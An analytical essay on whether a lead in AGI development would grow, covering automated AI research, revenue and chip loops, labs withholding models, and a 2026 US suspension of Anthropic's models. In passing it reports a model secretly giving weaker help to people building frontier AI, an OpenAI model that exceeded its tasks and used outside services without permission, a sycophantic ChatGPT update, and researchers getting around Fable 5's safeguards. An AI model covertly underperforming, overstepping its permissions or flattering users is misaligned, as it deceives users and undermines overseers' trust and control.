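If AGI spread as recent models have, the first company to build it would probably have an American rival within two to four months. A Chinese developer might follow six to nine months after the first release, or after a little more than a year if it could no longer learn from American models. A country's lead is therefore likely to last longer than a company's. Neither lead would leave much time to build new industries or weapons, unless AGI greatly sped up the work.

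Nobody has agreed how long a lead would be enough. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington who wanted a bigger lead over China how big a lead would be enough, and none had a clear answer. The lead needed depends on what the leader wants to do with it. Six months might be enough to test a dangerous system properly but not to rebuild an army.

The estimate also assumes that the leader would keep operating as AI companies do now. So far, followers have been able to rent the leader's models, hire its staff and learn from its announcements which ideas worked. A developer with AGI might stop selling its best model and have AI do most of its research, which would deprive followers of several of these advantages. But a distilled or stolen AGI could also help followers catch up in a way that today's models can't. And if progress became much faster, a six-month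 lag could mean a far larger difference in ability than it does now.

The lag may already be growing. According to Tom's Hardware, Chinese models trailed most of the big American labs in November 2026, after competing at the frontier on many tasks only a few months earlier. On hacking, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the best open model six to seven months behind in October, towards the upper end of the range AISI had found in July. American labs tightened their defences against distillation that autumn, Washington cut off access to rented chips, and AI began doing more of the research at the leading labs. If the gap keeps widening, it will be hard to tell how much is due to followers losing access to American technology and how much to the leaders' own faster progress.

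## Whether a lead feeds itself

A follower can stay six months behind and still lose ground if the leader speeds up. Suppose software efficiency, the amount of AI work a developer gets from the same chips, doubles every six months. The leader's software is then twice as efficient as the follower's. If efficiency doubles every month, a six-month lag is six doublings, so the leader's software is 64 times as efficient. In general, the ratio of the leader's efficiency to the follower's is 2^(lag/doubling time).

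A lead could help itself grow in three ways. The leader could use its AI to do more of its research, improve its models by learning from more users, and spend its sales revenue on more chips. Sytsma's model includes all three feedback loops, but Sytsma had to guess how strong they are.

### AI that does AI research

To explain a software intelligence explosion, Eth and Davidson imagine a single AGI that writes one research paper a month. Two papers contain enough new ideas to double its efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two AGIs. The easiest ideas come first, so each later doubling takes more papers.

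If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, the AGIs need 6 papers for the second doubling and 18 for the third. Two AGIs write 6 papers in three months, and four AGIs write 18 in four and a half, so progress slows down even though the workforce keeps doubling. But if each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers, the second needs 3 papers and takes a month and a half, and the third needs 4.5 and takes just over a month. Every doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before, so in theory infinitely many would fit into eight months, though real software would reach some limit first.

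Progress speeds up if each doubling of software takes less than twice as much research as the last. Eth and Davidson express this as r, the number of times software doubles when the total research done so far doubles. Each doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last, but twice as many AIs are available to do it. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last, so the doublings get shorter if r is above 1.

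Suppose the first doubling takes a month. If r is 3, the next four doublings take about 19, 12, 8 and 5 days. If r is 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, but software still improves about 30-fold in the first year. In this second case, a developer that automated its research six months before a rival would be more than ten times ahead in software when the rival began, even though its own progress was already slowing. A head start could therefore matter a great deal even without an explosion.

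Eth and Davidson cite estimates of r of 0.8 for computer chess, 1.4 for image recognition and 3.5 for programs that solve certain logic problems. Their best guess is between 1 and 4, because these estimates leave out some kinds of improvement. A later review, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), cites central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three areas of AI research. Most of these figures are above 1, but they are very uncertain. The plausible range for image recognition alone is 0.8 to 2.4.

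### How much of the work Claude does

AI already does a large share of AI research. Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. The company also rates its research and development on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy, as Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains. In August, Claude "led" 26% of the work, meaning it completed most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. That was up from less than 1% in February. Claude did at least a substantial part of more than 90% of the work, but it wasn't fully autonomous in any area that Anthropic measured.

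Anthropic's own models produced these ratings from Slack messages and other internal records, so Claude was in effect grading its own work. The ratings also don't show how much faster the research went. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. Nobody may have bothered to do some of the tasks without Claude.

The amount of code has the same problem. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the non-profit METR, calculates that this makes each researcher more than twice as productive. The calculation assumes that a line of code is as useful as before, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion.

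Deciding what to try next is probably harder to automate than writing code. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an experiment in which Claude chose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude matched the human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

METR, which evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data to find out whether all this was speeding up progress. Its main result, quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, is that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. It guesses that AI caused about 80% of the current speed-up, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

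The 1.9 figure has a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, but the true uncertainty is larger. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR got 1.4 when it included models from all developers, and between 1.1 and 2.9 with other analysis methods. The benchmarks also favour tasks with answers that are easy to check, so progress on other work may have sped up less.

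Outsiders can't check most of the evidence. Anthropic could remove confidential information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it removed most of what METR found most informative. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up could give others "a road map" for going faster. If he is right, rivals could copy part of the speed-up, and Anthropic's advantage depends partly on keeping those details secret.

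The findings bear on an earlier dispute about how much AI must help researchers before overall progress doubles. When staff said that Claude made them about four times as productive, Anthropic estimated that doubling progress would take a gain roughly ten times as large, or about 40-fold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guessed that researchers working about five times as fast would be enough. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, staff were reporting a 12-fold gain by October. METR considers such polls weak evidence, and people probably overestimate how much AI helps them. But if the pace has doubled, and mostly because of AI, then it took far less than a 40-fold gain.

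### Whether the loop can sustain itself

Progress can double in speed without continuing to accelerate. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimated whether AI's help was strong enough to keep progress accelerating with the same number of researchers and chips. Their condition is:

(return to research) × (research gain per point) × (points from efficiency) > 1

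Points are measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined benchmark score on which the best models have gained about 14 points a year. Cunningham and colleagues set the return to research at 1, because research effort and training efficiency have both roughly tripled every year. They use 6.5 for the last term, so doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points. The condition holds if each point makes research at least 15% more productive, since 1/6.5 is about 0.15.

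They estimate the actual gain at about 9% since coding agents appeared. At that rate, doubling efficiency makes research about 1.5 times as productive, but the next doubling takes twice as much research. So the loop adds to progress but can't yet keep it accelerating without more people or chips.

This conclusion depends heavily on the inputs. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that efficiency across the whole process of building a model improves tenfold a year. If that replaced the tripling and nothing else changed, the threshold would fall to about 7%, and the loop would already sustain itself. But the threshold is higher than 15% if research effort is growing much faster than threefold, and OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. The 9% is also uncertain because it comes from engineers'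 reports of their own productivity, and Cunningham and colleagues think the figure has been rising.

The loop could also speed up some kinds of progress and then stall. If the code that runs a model's calculations already gets 50% of what a chip could theoretically deliver, AI can at most double the code's speed. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers have put much of their effort. An AI could get extremely good at making AI more efficient while improving more slowly at running a company or treating patients.

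### The need for experiments

Sceptics of a software intelligence explosion point out that AI researchers learn by running experiments, which need chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its research compute in 2024 for final training runs. A million AI researchers sharing the chips that a few thousand people use now might spend most of their time waiting for results. The historical estimates of r don't resolve this objection, because the supply of chips was growing throughout, and some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from more compute.

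Eth and Davidson reply that better software reduces the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more of them. They add that researchers can often predict how a large model will behave from small ones, as OpenAI did with GPT-4 using models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. AI researchers could also find bugs before an experiment starts, stop it as soon as the result is clear, and spend more time on methods that need few chips, such as better instructions and tools for existing models.

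The reply that small models can predict how large ones will behave is the most important and the least certain. If the next useful idea works only in very large models, experiments have to grow along with the best models, and cheaper computing might never catch up with their cost. Training also takes time. If each generation takes three months to train, the AI that designs the next one can't improve every week, although developers could shorten the training runs or improve models without retraining them from scratch.

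Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tested the objection with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They asked whether researchers and compute are substitutes, so that more of one can make up for less of the other, or complements, so that a lab needs both. They found substitutes with their basic statistical model, but complements when they accounted for the growing size of the best AI models. The data therefore supported either side, depending on how large an experiment has to be.

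In 2026, METR saw no sign that a lack of compute, data or new ideas would significantly hold back Anthropic over the next 12 months. It wasn't confident, because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the study. The finding doesn't test Eth and Davidson's claim, since Anthropic was still adding chips. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a better test, in which a lab gives its teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, but admit this would be expensive.

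If experiments need a lot of compute, a Chinese lab with excellent AI researchers but a sixteenth of an American lab's chips would gain much less from those researchers than the American lab would. If experiments don't need much compute, a lab with a small lead in software could overtake a competitor with far more hardware.

### Whether the follower speeds up too

Automated research widens the lag in months only if the leader's AI helps the leader more than the follower's AI helps the follower. Anthropic may have had such an advantage in 2026. The Indian Express reports that between July and October, Anthropic finished training three models that it had not released, so its researchers could use AI that competitors couldn't rent.

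Competitors are automating too. OpenAI wants to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and its 100-fold increase in coding agents' share of compute suggests that it isn't far behind Anthropic in using them. If both companies doubled their pace, a six-month lag would grow from 7 to 14 points on the index.

Amodei's proposed limits on AI's role in its own development would directly weaken this loop. But a government could enforce these limits only if it knew how fast a lab was improving, and METR found that Anthropic's public risk report in August understated the acceleration.

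### Learning from use

Today's models mostly stop learning when their developer finishes training them. In Patel's scenario, one model keeps learning from every job it does, and Nadella accepted that this would end the contest. If 100,000 copies of the model worked in tax offices for a month, together they would gain more than 8,000 years of experience. The improved model would then attract more customers, and it would learn more from the work it did for them.

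Much of that experience would be repetitive, since tax offices see the same mistakes every year. A lead in experience also doesn't have to grow. Suppose the leader's model has done three times as much work as the follower's, and both totals triple every year. The follower reaches the leader's present total in a year and stays a year behind after that. The leader gets further ahead only if its share of customers keeps growing or it learns more from each one.

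The technical problem is changing a model continually without damaging what it already knows. Developers can let a model keep notes about a user or project and read them later. The notes help with that user or project, but they don't change the model's weights, and nothing learned at one company reaches another. Developers usually collect examples, train the next version on them and release it weeks or months later.

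Something closer to Patel's loop already exists for narrow tasks. The code editor Cursor suggests a programmer's next edit. In 2025, its makers were retraining the model behind those suggestions several times a day, using records of which ones people had accepted. They could do this because they controlled the editor and could see what users did next. A company that supplies a model through an API often can't see whether the model's answers were any good. This fits Nadella's prediction that much of the value will go to companies that hold the customer's data.

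Training on user feedback can also make a model worse. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version flattered people so much that OpenAI withdrew it within days. A model that learned from millions of people with nobody checking the results could spread such a mistake to every job at once.

Contracts limit what AI developers can learn from the most valuable work their models do. In March 2023, OpenAI stopped training on data sent through its API unless the customer agreed. Anthropic's commercial terms also rule out training on business customers' content. In 2025, Anthropic began training on the chats of consumers who didn't opt out, but it excluded business accounts. A developer can therefore learn more easily from a consumer planning a holiday than from a bank assessing loans.

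These terms could change. A developer might offer a large discount to companies that let it train on their work, and a struggling company might well accept. But a bank that accepted would be paying to train a model its competitors also use. If its staff know how to assess a certain kind of loan better than anyone else, sharing that knowledge could cost the bank more than the discount saved.

Customer contracts don't stop a developer from learning from its own staff's use of AI. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that more than 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at Anthropic at any one time in August. The agents' records show what worked, what failed and where people had to step in. If Anthropic trains on these records, learning from use could progress faster in AI research than in the rest of the economy, and could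 strengthen the first loop well before Patel's scenario becomes possible.

Even a model that had learned every job might lose its advantage. To keep learning, it would have to go on working for customers everywhere, and competitors could train their own models on its answers, which usually takes fewer resources than learning from experience.

### Reinvested revenue

A leader with higher sales can buy more chips, train a better model and increase its sales again. The figures that Cunningham and colleagues use for research also give a rough estimate of this effect. Doubling training compute adds about 4.5 points to a model's score, or a little under four months of progress at 14 points a year. A developer that could afford twice as much training as its nearest rival would therefore gain a useful lead, but not a huge one.

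This loop would keep accelerating by itself only if each extra point raised revenue by about 15%, assuming developers spend a constant share of revenue on training. A pace of 14 points a year would require revenue to grow about 8.6-fold annually. Cunningham and colleagues put typical growth at about threefold, with Anthropic as an exception. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives higher figures for the frontier companies: 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and an annual rate of eightfold early in 2026.

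The last figure is close to the threshold, but it probably overstates the strength of the loop. Some of the growth came from companies just starting to use models they could have bought months earlier. Faster progress also raises the threshold, because more points a year have to produce more revenue. And growth that every developer shares doesn't widen the gap between them.

So far, investors have let followers spend much more than they earn. Cunningham and colleagues note that labs' budgets depend largely on what investors expect, not on current sales. In 2024, OpenAI earned several times as much as Anthropic, but Anthropic could still pay to compete because it raised money from Amazon, Google and others. By the third quarter of 2026, it was earning more than OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI had hardly any revenue from AI in 2024, when it built a data centre with 100,000 Nvidia chips in about four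 months. Google and Meta can pay for AI with their advertising profits.

Outside capital could also strengthen a lead. If investors decided that one company was about to win, they might give it hundreds of billions of dollars and refuse to lend to the others. This could happen much faster than customers change suppliers. Cunningham and colleagues found no reliable estimate of how much a better model lowers a lab's cost of raising money, an effect that may matter more to this loop than the lab's sales.

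Some of the leader's revenue can also go to its rivals. Anthropic rents much of its compute from Google, Amazon and Microsoft, so part of the money it earns by beating Gemini goes to Google, which can use it to build more data centres. A company that owned its chips would keep more of the benefit, but it would first need to raise the money to build the data centres.

Followers also benefit when the supply of chips grows quickly. Cunningham and colleagues cite Epoch AI's estimate that the total computing power of the world's AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. If the leader has four times as much compute as a follower and both keep their share, in about 14 months the follower will have as much as the leader has now.

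That growth may not last. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of newly sold chips was growing 2.5-fold a year, down from about sixfold in 2023. If supply growth slows while demand keeps rising, developers will have to outbid each other, and higher sales will matter more. The leader could also reserve chips years in advance, as Anthropic has done with its commitments of about $895 billion. Those contracts would protect its lead if sales kept growing, but if a rival released a better model and customers left, Anthropic would still have to pay for the chips.

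Investors can do less to help a follower in another country. An American start-up with enough money can buy or rent the same chips as OpenAI, but a Chinese lab can't as long as the United States enforces its export controls, even if the Chinese government offers to pay. The revenue loop is therefore more likely to widen the gap between the two countries than between two American companies, at least until China can make enough good chips.

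## Whether the leader would sell its best models or keep them

The view of AI as a utility assumes that the leader will sell its best model. In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all kept powerful models from most of their customers, at least for a while. They usually gave safety as the reason, but a leader might also make more money by keeping its best model than by selling it.

### When keeping a model would pay

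In Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell* (July 2026), the journalist Alex Kantrowitz argued that a lab's best commercial strategy depends on the size of its lead. He thinks one or two labs far ahead of everyone else should sell access to their models at a high markup. If several labs are level, competition drives down the price of models, and the profit comes from products built on them. A lab with a narrow lead, which is how Kantrowitz saw OpenAI and Anthropic, might do best to keep its newest model to itself and use it to build software that nobody could build with an older one.

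Kantrowitz thought five to seven labs might share the frontier, because China publishes open-weight models and Google, Meta and SpaceX don't need quick profits from AI. The leading labs already sell their own software, such as Claude Code. If they compete with their customers, they have less reason to sell them their best model.

On this reasoning, a lab should keep its model if:

extra profit from exclusive use > licence income given up

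Suppose, using invented numbers, that a lab has a six-month lead and would earn $6 billion a year after costs by renting out its best model. If it kept that model to itself, it could still rent out its previous one, but would earn only $2 billion a year after costs because other labs sell models just as good. Keeping the best model would therefore cost the lab $4 billion a year in lost profit, or $2 billion over the six months.

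In return, the lab builds accounting software that nobody else can match. Customers sign up steadily, and by the end of the six months the software is earning money at a rate of $2 billion a year. It has brought in about $500 million by then, which leaves the lab $1.5 billion worse off than if it had sold the model.

Other labs then catch up, and the income from renting out models is the same whichever choice the lab made. If the new customers all leave after three months, the lab loses $1 billion. If they stay for another nine months, it breaks even, and if they stay for two years, it gains $2.5 billion. The decision therefore depends heavily on how long customers stay once the lab's software is no longer better than competitors' software. This varies by product, since companies rarely change their accounting systems but people can switch chatbots in a minute.

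A lab with a lead of several years could charge much more for access to its best model, because customers would have no good alternative. If licences earned $30 billion a year, a lab that kept the model to itself would need successful products in a great many industries to replace that income. A lab with no lead would gain nothing by keeping its model, because other software companies could rent an equally good one elsewhere.

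A lab with a narrow lead also has little time to use it. The best American labs were about two to four months apart in May 2026. In that time, a lab would have to build a product and sell it to cautious companies, and its model might be only slightly better than the one its competitors were using. Kantrowitz's strategy is more plausible if AI can write the software in weeks.

The lab could also use its model for research, as Anthropic does, without having to stop selling it. Refusing customers helps the lab's research only if they would use chips that its researchers need, or if some of them are rival labs that would use the model to speed up their own research. A lab worried about rivals could sell the model for everything except AI development.

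### Why labs sell

Kantrowitz accepts that keeping the best models would probably "demolish" the labs' API revenue just as they were preparing to go public. Anthropic can't easily afford to lose that revenue, because it has to pay for the compute it has reserved. A company with a rich parent, such as Google, could wait longer for the profits from exclusive use.

Keeping a model private also doesn't keep its abilities scarce for long. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reports that when Anthropic restricted its Mythos Preview model in April, Logan Graham, who leads its team for testing dangerous abilities, expected other developers to release similarly capable models within 6 to 18 months. If a rival is about to sell a similar model, a lab that waits gives up revenue and may also lose customers.

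AI labs also lack most of what they would need to enter other industries. Amodei told Patel that Claude Code began as an internal tool. Anthropic employed hundreds of programmers, so it could see what worked before selling the tool. He gave this as the reason Anthropic launched a coding product and not a drug company. Amodei trained as a biologist, but Anthropic had none of the resources needed to develop and sell medicines.

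That was in February. By June, protein design experts using Anthropic's latest model had found strong drug candidates for 9 of 14 proteins, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The company said it was investigating the candidates. To bring them to market, it would still need years of clinical trials, factories and regulators' approval, so selling the model to drug companies is probably still the easier way to profit from it. The temptation to keep a model is strongest in software, because software needs far fewer outside assets.

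In an interview the same week as Kantrowitz's article, Altman rejected the idea of keeping the best AI in-house. "I want to put that in everyone's hands," he said, and he called the concentration of power with AI "a terrifying thing" (quoted in Big Technology). This is a statement of intent, and OpenAI could fulfill it by offering its best model only through ChatGPT, where people could use it but couldn't build competing products on it as API customers can.

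### What labs held back in 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April but offered it only through a programme to find and fix flaws in important software. Its *Project Glasswing* names 11 outside launch partners, including Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business, and more than 40 other organisations also got access. They paid $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, although Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use. The company said the model had already found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities.

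On 9 June, Anthropic released the next version under two names, Claude Fable 5 for everyone and Claude Mythos 5 for vetted partners. Both are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has extra safeguards. Separate AI systems check for requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, or attempts at distillation, and pass them to the weaker Opus 4.8. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Both versions cost less than half as much as Mythos Preview.

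Fable 5 had another restriction, which Anthropic disclosed only in the model's 319-page safety document. If someone seemed to be developing a frontier AI model, Fable 5 would give deliberately weaker help without telling them. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. After an outcry, it apologised and made the restriction visible, as Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, but didn't remove it.

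Three days after the launch, a US government order led Anthropic to suspend both models for everyone. Access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

In August, Anthropic disclosed an internal model, Model 2, that seemed more powerful than Mythos 5. Anthropic's staff used both models heavily for coding, agent work and producing data, but the company had no plans to release Model 2, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026). A lab that doesn't release a model isn't necessarily hoarding it. Anthropic said it routinely trains experimental models that it never intends to sell. Model 2 was a smaller improvement than Mythos had been, so it may not have been worth turning into a product.

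OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra that month because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the company's "critical" level of hacking ability. In September, OpenAI decided that the model had reached that level and released it widely, but at first limited the model's strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers (Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026)). OpenAI then cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra the day before its developer conference. According to Xataka (2026), that model had failed alignment tests by going beyond its tasks and using outside services without permission.

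Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September and also gave it first to selected cybersecurity teams. Paying API customers and subscribers to its most expensive plan would get access next, but Google gave no date. The first partners couldn't resell or share their access, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks*. Google was already using Argon widely within the company. Its agents had freed more than 300 tebibytes of memory across Google's data centres and were rewriting hundreds of thousands of lines of code, according to Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (2026).

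Mathematics gave the clearest sign of how far internal models had moved ahead of the ones on sale. The Anthropic mathematician who proved the Riemann hypothesis in November used an unreleased version of Claude, and an unreleased OpenAI model had helped to prove hundreds of other results. Customers could read these proofs without having access to the models that helped produce them.

### The debate inside OpenAI and Anthropic

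In November, Axios reported that many employees at both companies thought their unreleased models were too powerful to release safely. It had spoken to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal discussions. The report, summarised in Yeni Şafak's *Models seen as too powerful to release*, describes a debate over whether future frontier models should stay inside the companies. Some employees thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

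The labs were also considering a middle course of offering their strongest systems only for certain business, scientific and mathematical uses, according to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*. This would bring in some revenue and give the labs more control over what customers did with the systems. It would also leave most software companies building with weaker models than the labs had, much as Kantrowitz's strategy would, even if the labs' reasons for choosing it weren't commercial.

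An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold models back "even when it costs us". OpenAI said it had new safety requirements that could slow its releases, according to IBTimes UK. Statements like these are easy to make, but Anthropic had also delayed training a recent model to improve security, and OpenAI had cancelled a launch.

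Some employees feared that executives would put profit before safety, presumably by releasing models too soon. If so, people inside the companies expect the profit to come from selling the models. Under Kantrowitz's strategy, executives would instead want to keep the models, and safety staff would have little reason to object to a delay. The report relies on unnamed sources who may have been unusually worried, so we can't tell from it how common these fears were at either company.

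### Four possible motives

A lab could hold back a model to reduce safety risks, conserve scarce chips, prevent copying or gain a commercial advantage. The same restriction can serve all four purposes, so the lab's statements are not enough to establish its motives, and some kinds of behaviour are better evidence.

| Motive | What would point to it |
| --- | --- |
| Safety | The lab blocks dangerous uses but sells the rest, and also limits its own use if the model might escape control |
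| Scarce compute | The lab raises prices or rations use, and stops when it gets more chips |
| Protection from copying | The lab hides the model's reasoning and blocks bulk collection of answers, but allows ordinary work |
| Commercial advantage | The lab's own products use a model that competing software companies can't rent |

The safety motive explains much of the record. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to Google and Microsoft, which compete with it, and to many other companies that could fix their own software. A lab would have left these companies out if it were trying to build better products than theirs. The danger was also real, since Mythos took 31 minutes in one test to write an attack on an already disclosed flaw in Windows, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

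The record fits a fear of misuse by customers better than a fear of losing control of the model. A lab can prevent customers from misusing a model by keeping it inside the company, but an uncontrollable model would be dangerous there too. Anthropic uses Model 2 heavily inside the company, which would be hard to justify if it thought the model might escape its control. But OpenAI's September pause in training and testing its most capable models fits a fear of losing control better, because the pause slowed the company's own work.

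Scarce compute also played a part. The Decoder reported that in a draft announcement leaked before Mythos Preview's launch, Anthropic called the model "very expensive for us to serve" and promised to make it more efficient before a general release. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it included the model in subscriptions for only two weeks and said it would restore subscribers' access when it had enough capacity. API customers could use the model from the first day because they paid for every token.

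But a lab that is only short of chips can usually raise its price until demand falls. Anthropic instead refused most customers at any price while giving selected partners free use. Scarcity explains even less about Argon. Google planned to charge $2 and $10 per million tokens at first, a fifth of Fable 5's price, and then double the rates. Google might have been willing to sell at a loss for a while, but a company would not normally price a model this way if it could barely serve it.

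Fable 5's distillation safeguard is the clearest example of protection from copying, because Anthropic openly states its purpose. The week Google announced Argon, OpenAI shut down a campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning, which it blamed partly on people linked to Moonshot. Xataka takes this as a sign that restricted access protects a competitive advantage as well as the public. Restricting access could do both, because a copied model might lack the original's safeguards. But a lab that cared only about copying would have little reason to block an ordinary customer's question about viruses.

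The limits on AI development come closest to a commercial restriction. Jeremy Howard, who runs the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic was using its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who later joined OpenAI, said the secrecy strengthened the argument that safety was an excuse for monopoly (Goldman). Anthropic said it didn't want to speed up developers who were willing to break its terms of use. That could be true, but the limits would also protect its lead if better models speed up the research that produces the next ones.

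There is less evidence that labs have followed Kantrowitz's strategy with ordinary software. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that when the model returned in July, it was available through the API on the same day as in Claude Code and the company's other products, so a competing coding company could build on it too. The evidence would be stronger if Anthropic released a much better version of Claude Code and refused to offer the model behind it through the API. Google's use of Argon in its own data centres is a weaker example, because it lowers Google's costs but may not be why outsiders had to wait.

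If a lab starts selling a withheld model after a rival releases an equally good one, that doesn't reveal why the lab withheld it. A lab that wanted exclusive use would start selling because its model was no longer exclusive, but a lab worried about misuse might also start selling because criminals could already use the rival's model. Internal records would be more useful, especially if they showed which customers a lab had refused and how it divided its chips between research and sales. Outside testers could also check whether a withheld model was dangerous enough to justify the restrictions. Without access to these records and models, people have to rely mostly on what the labs choose to publish.

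### When the government decides who may buy

On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The order gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

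The order followed a report from Amazon, one of Anthropic's main business partners, whose researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The report set off the events that took Anthropic's best product off the market. It reportedly made the White House worry about Chinese access to the model (RANE, 2026).

Anthropic later said that the method had led Fable 5 to identify some software flaws and show how to exploit one of them. It tested other models and found that several could identify the same flaws, and that all eight it tried, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese developer Moonshot, could write the same demonstration. If Anthropic is right, the order can't have done much to keep this particular ability from China. But the company had an obvious interest in that conclusion, and officials may have feared that the method would unlock more dangerous abilities.

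The government didn't seem to want the model off the market permanently. David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, wrote that the administration hoped Anthropic would fix the problem and return Fable 5 to general release "as soon as possible" (InfoQ (2026)). Anthropic trained a new safeguard that blocked the reported method more than 99% of the time, although it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. On 26 June, the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and four days later it lifted the controls on both models.

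In return, Anthropic promised to give officials early access to important new models, report serious security problems and provide computing power for government research. The Commerce Department's letter also mentions working with the government on how to release future models. Cybersecurity News (2026) reports that the department kept the right to bring back the restrictions if Anthropic broke its promises or circumstances changed. Anthropic had just lost its best products for more than two weeks, so ignoring these commitments would be a large risk.

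Washington also put pressure on OpenAI, asking it to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Google said it was taking part in the government's voluntary process for testing models before release. Anthropic thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a law with technical standards and clear procedures, and no such procedures existed in June.

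The suspension shows that a lab's decision to sell isn't final. It also shows that a lab can't escape government control by keeping a model to itself, because the order covered Anthropic's foreign employees. It doesn't show whether officials could force a lab to sell a model it wanted to keep, which would probably require different legal powers.

The order made AI look to customers less like electricity and more like weapons, which companies need permission to sell abroad. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised developers and their customers to consider whether they needed to check users' nationality. Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* suggested that companies might need open models they could own, or might do better to avoid the newest models.

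The order covered every foreign national, so it applied to a British hospital as well as a Chinese laboratory. This conflicts with the White House's aim of having allies build on American technology, because allies who fear another sudden suspension have a reason to choose open-weight models, and many of the best are Chinese.

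## Whether a lead could become military dominance

A lead in AI would not let a country dominate a rival that can still destroy its cities, even if governments treat powerful AI models like weapons. China and Russia both have nuclear missiles, so to dominate either of them, the leading country would have to prevent retaliation or survive it.

Sam Winter-Levy, who raised this problem with Davidson, discussed it in an 80,000 Hours interview alongside Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official. They argued that the risks and stakes of the AI race depend on whether nuclear deterrence lasts. While it does, even a country with far better AI can't force its preferences on a nuclear-armed rival, but if deterrence fails, the leader could threaten and coerce everyone else.

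A big advantage in weapons is not enough for military dominance. Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, later said that the United States had about 5,000 strategic warheads at the time and the Soviet Union about 300. American leaders still secretly agreed to remove missiles from Turkey to end the crisis. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) points out that the United States might win an all-out war with China but isn't willing to risk a major city to do so.

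### How many warheads could get through

Suppose a rival has 600 nuclear warheads, roughly China's total in 2025. The leader destroys 95% of them in a surprise attack, and its missile defences stop 90% of the 30 that remain. Three still get through. In general, the number is:

N × (1 − d) × (1 − m)

N is the number of warheads, d is the share that the attack destroys, and m is the share of the rest that the defences stop. If each warhead's fate were independent, the leader would have about a 5% chance of avoiding any hit. For a 90% chance, no more than about one warhead in 5,700 could get past both the attack and the defences. Warheads on the same submarine survive or sink together, so the real odds would be different, but the leader's attack and defences would still need to be nearly perfect combined.

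### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

Missile silos don't move, so a rival's ability to retaliate depends heavily on submarines and on missiles carried by trucks. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) warn that AI could make both much easier to find. AI could search satellite images and underwater recordings for signs that people miss, and the software might improve within months.

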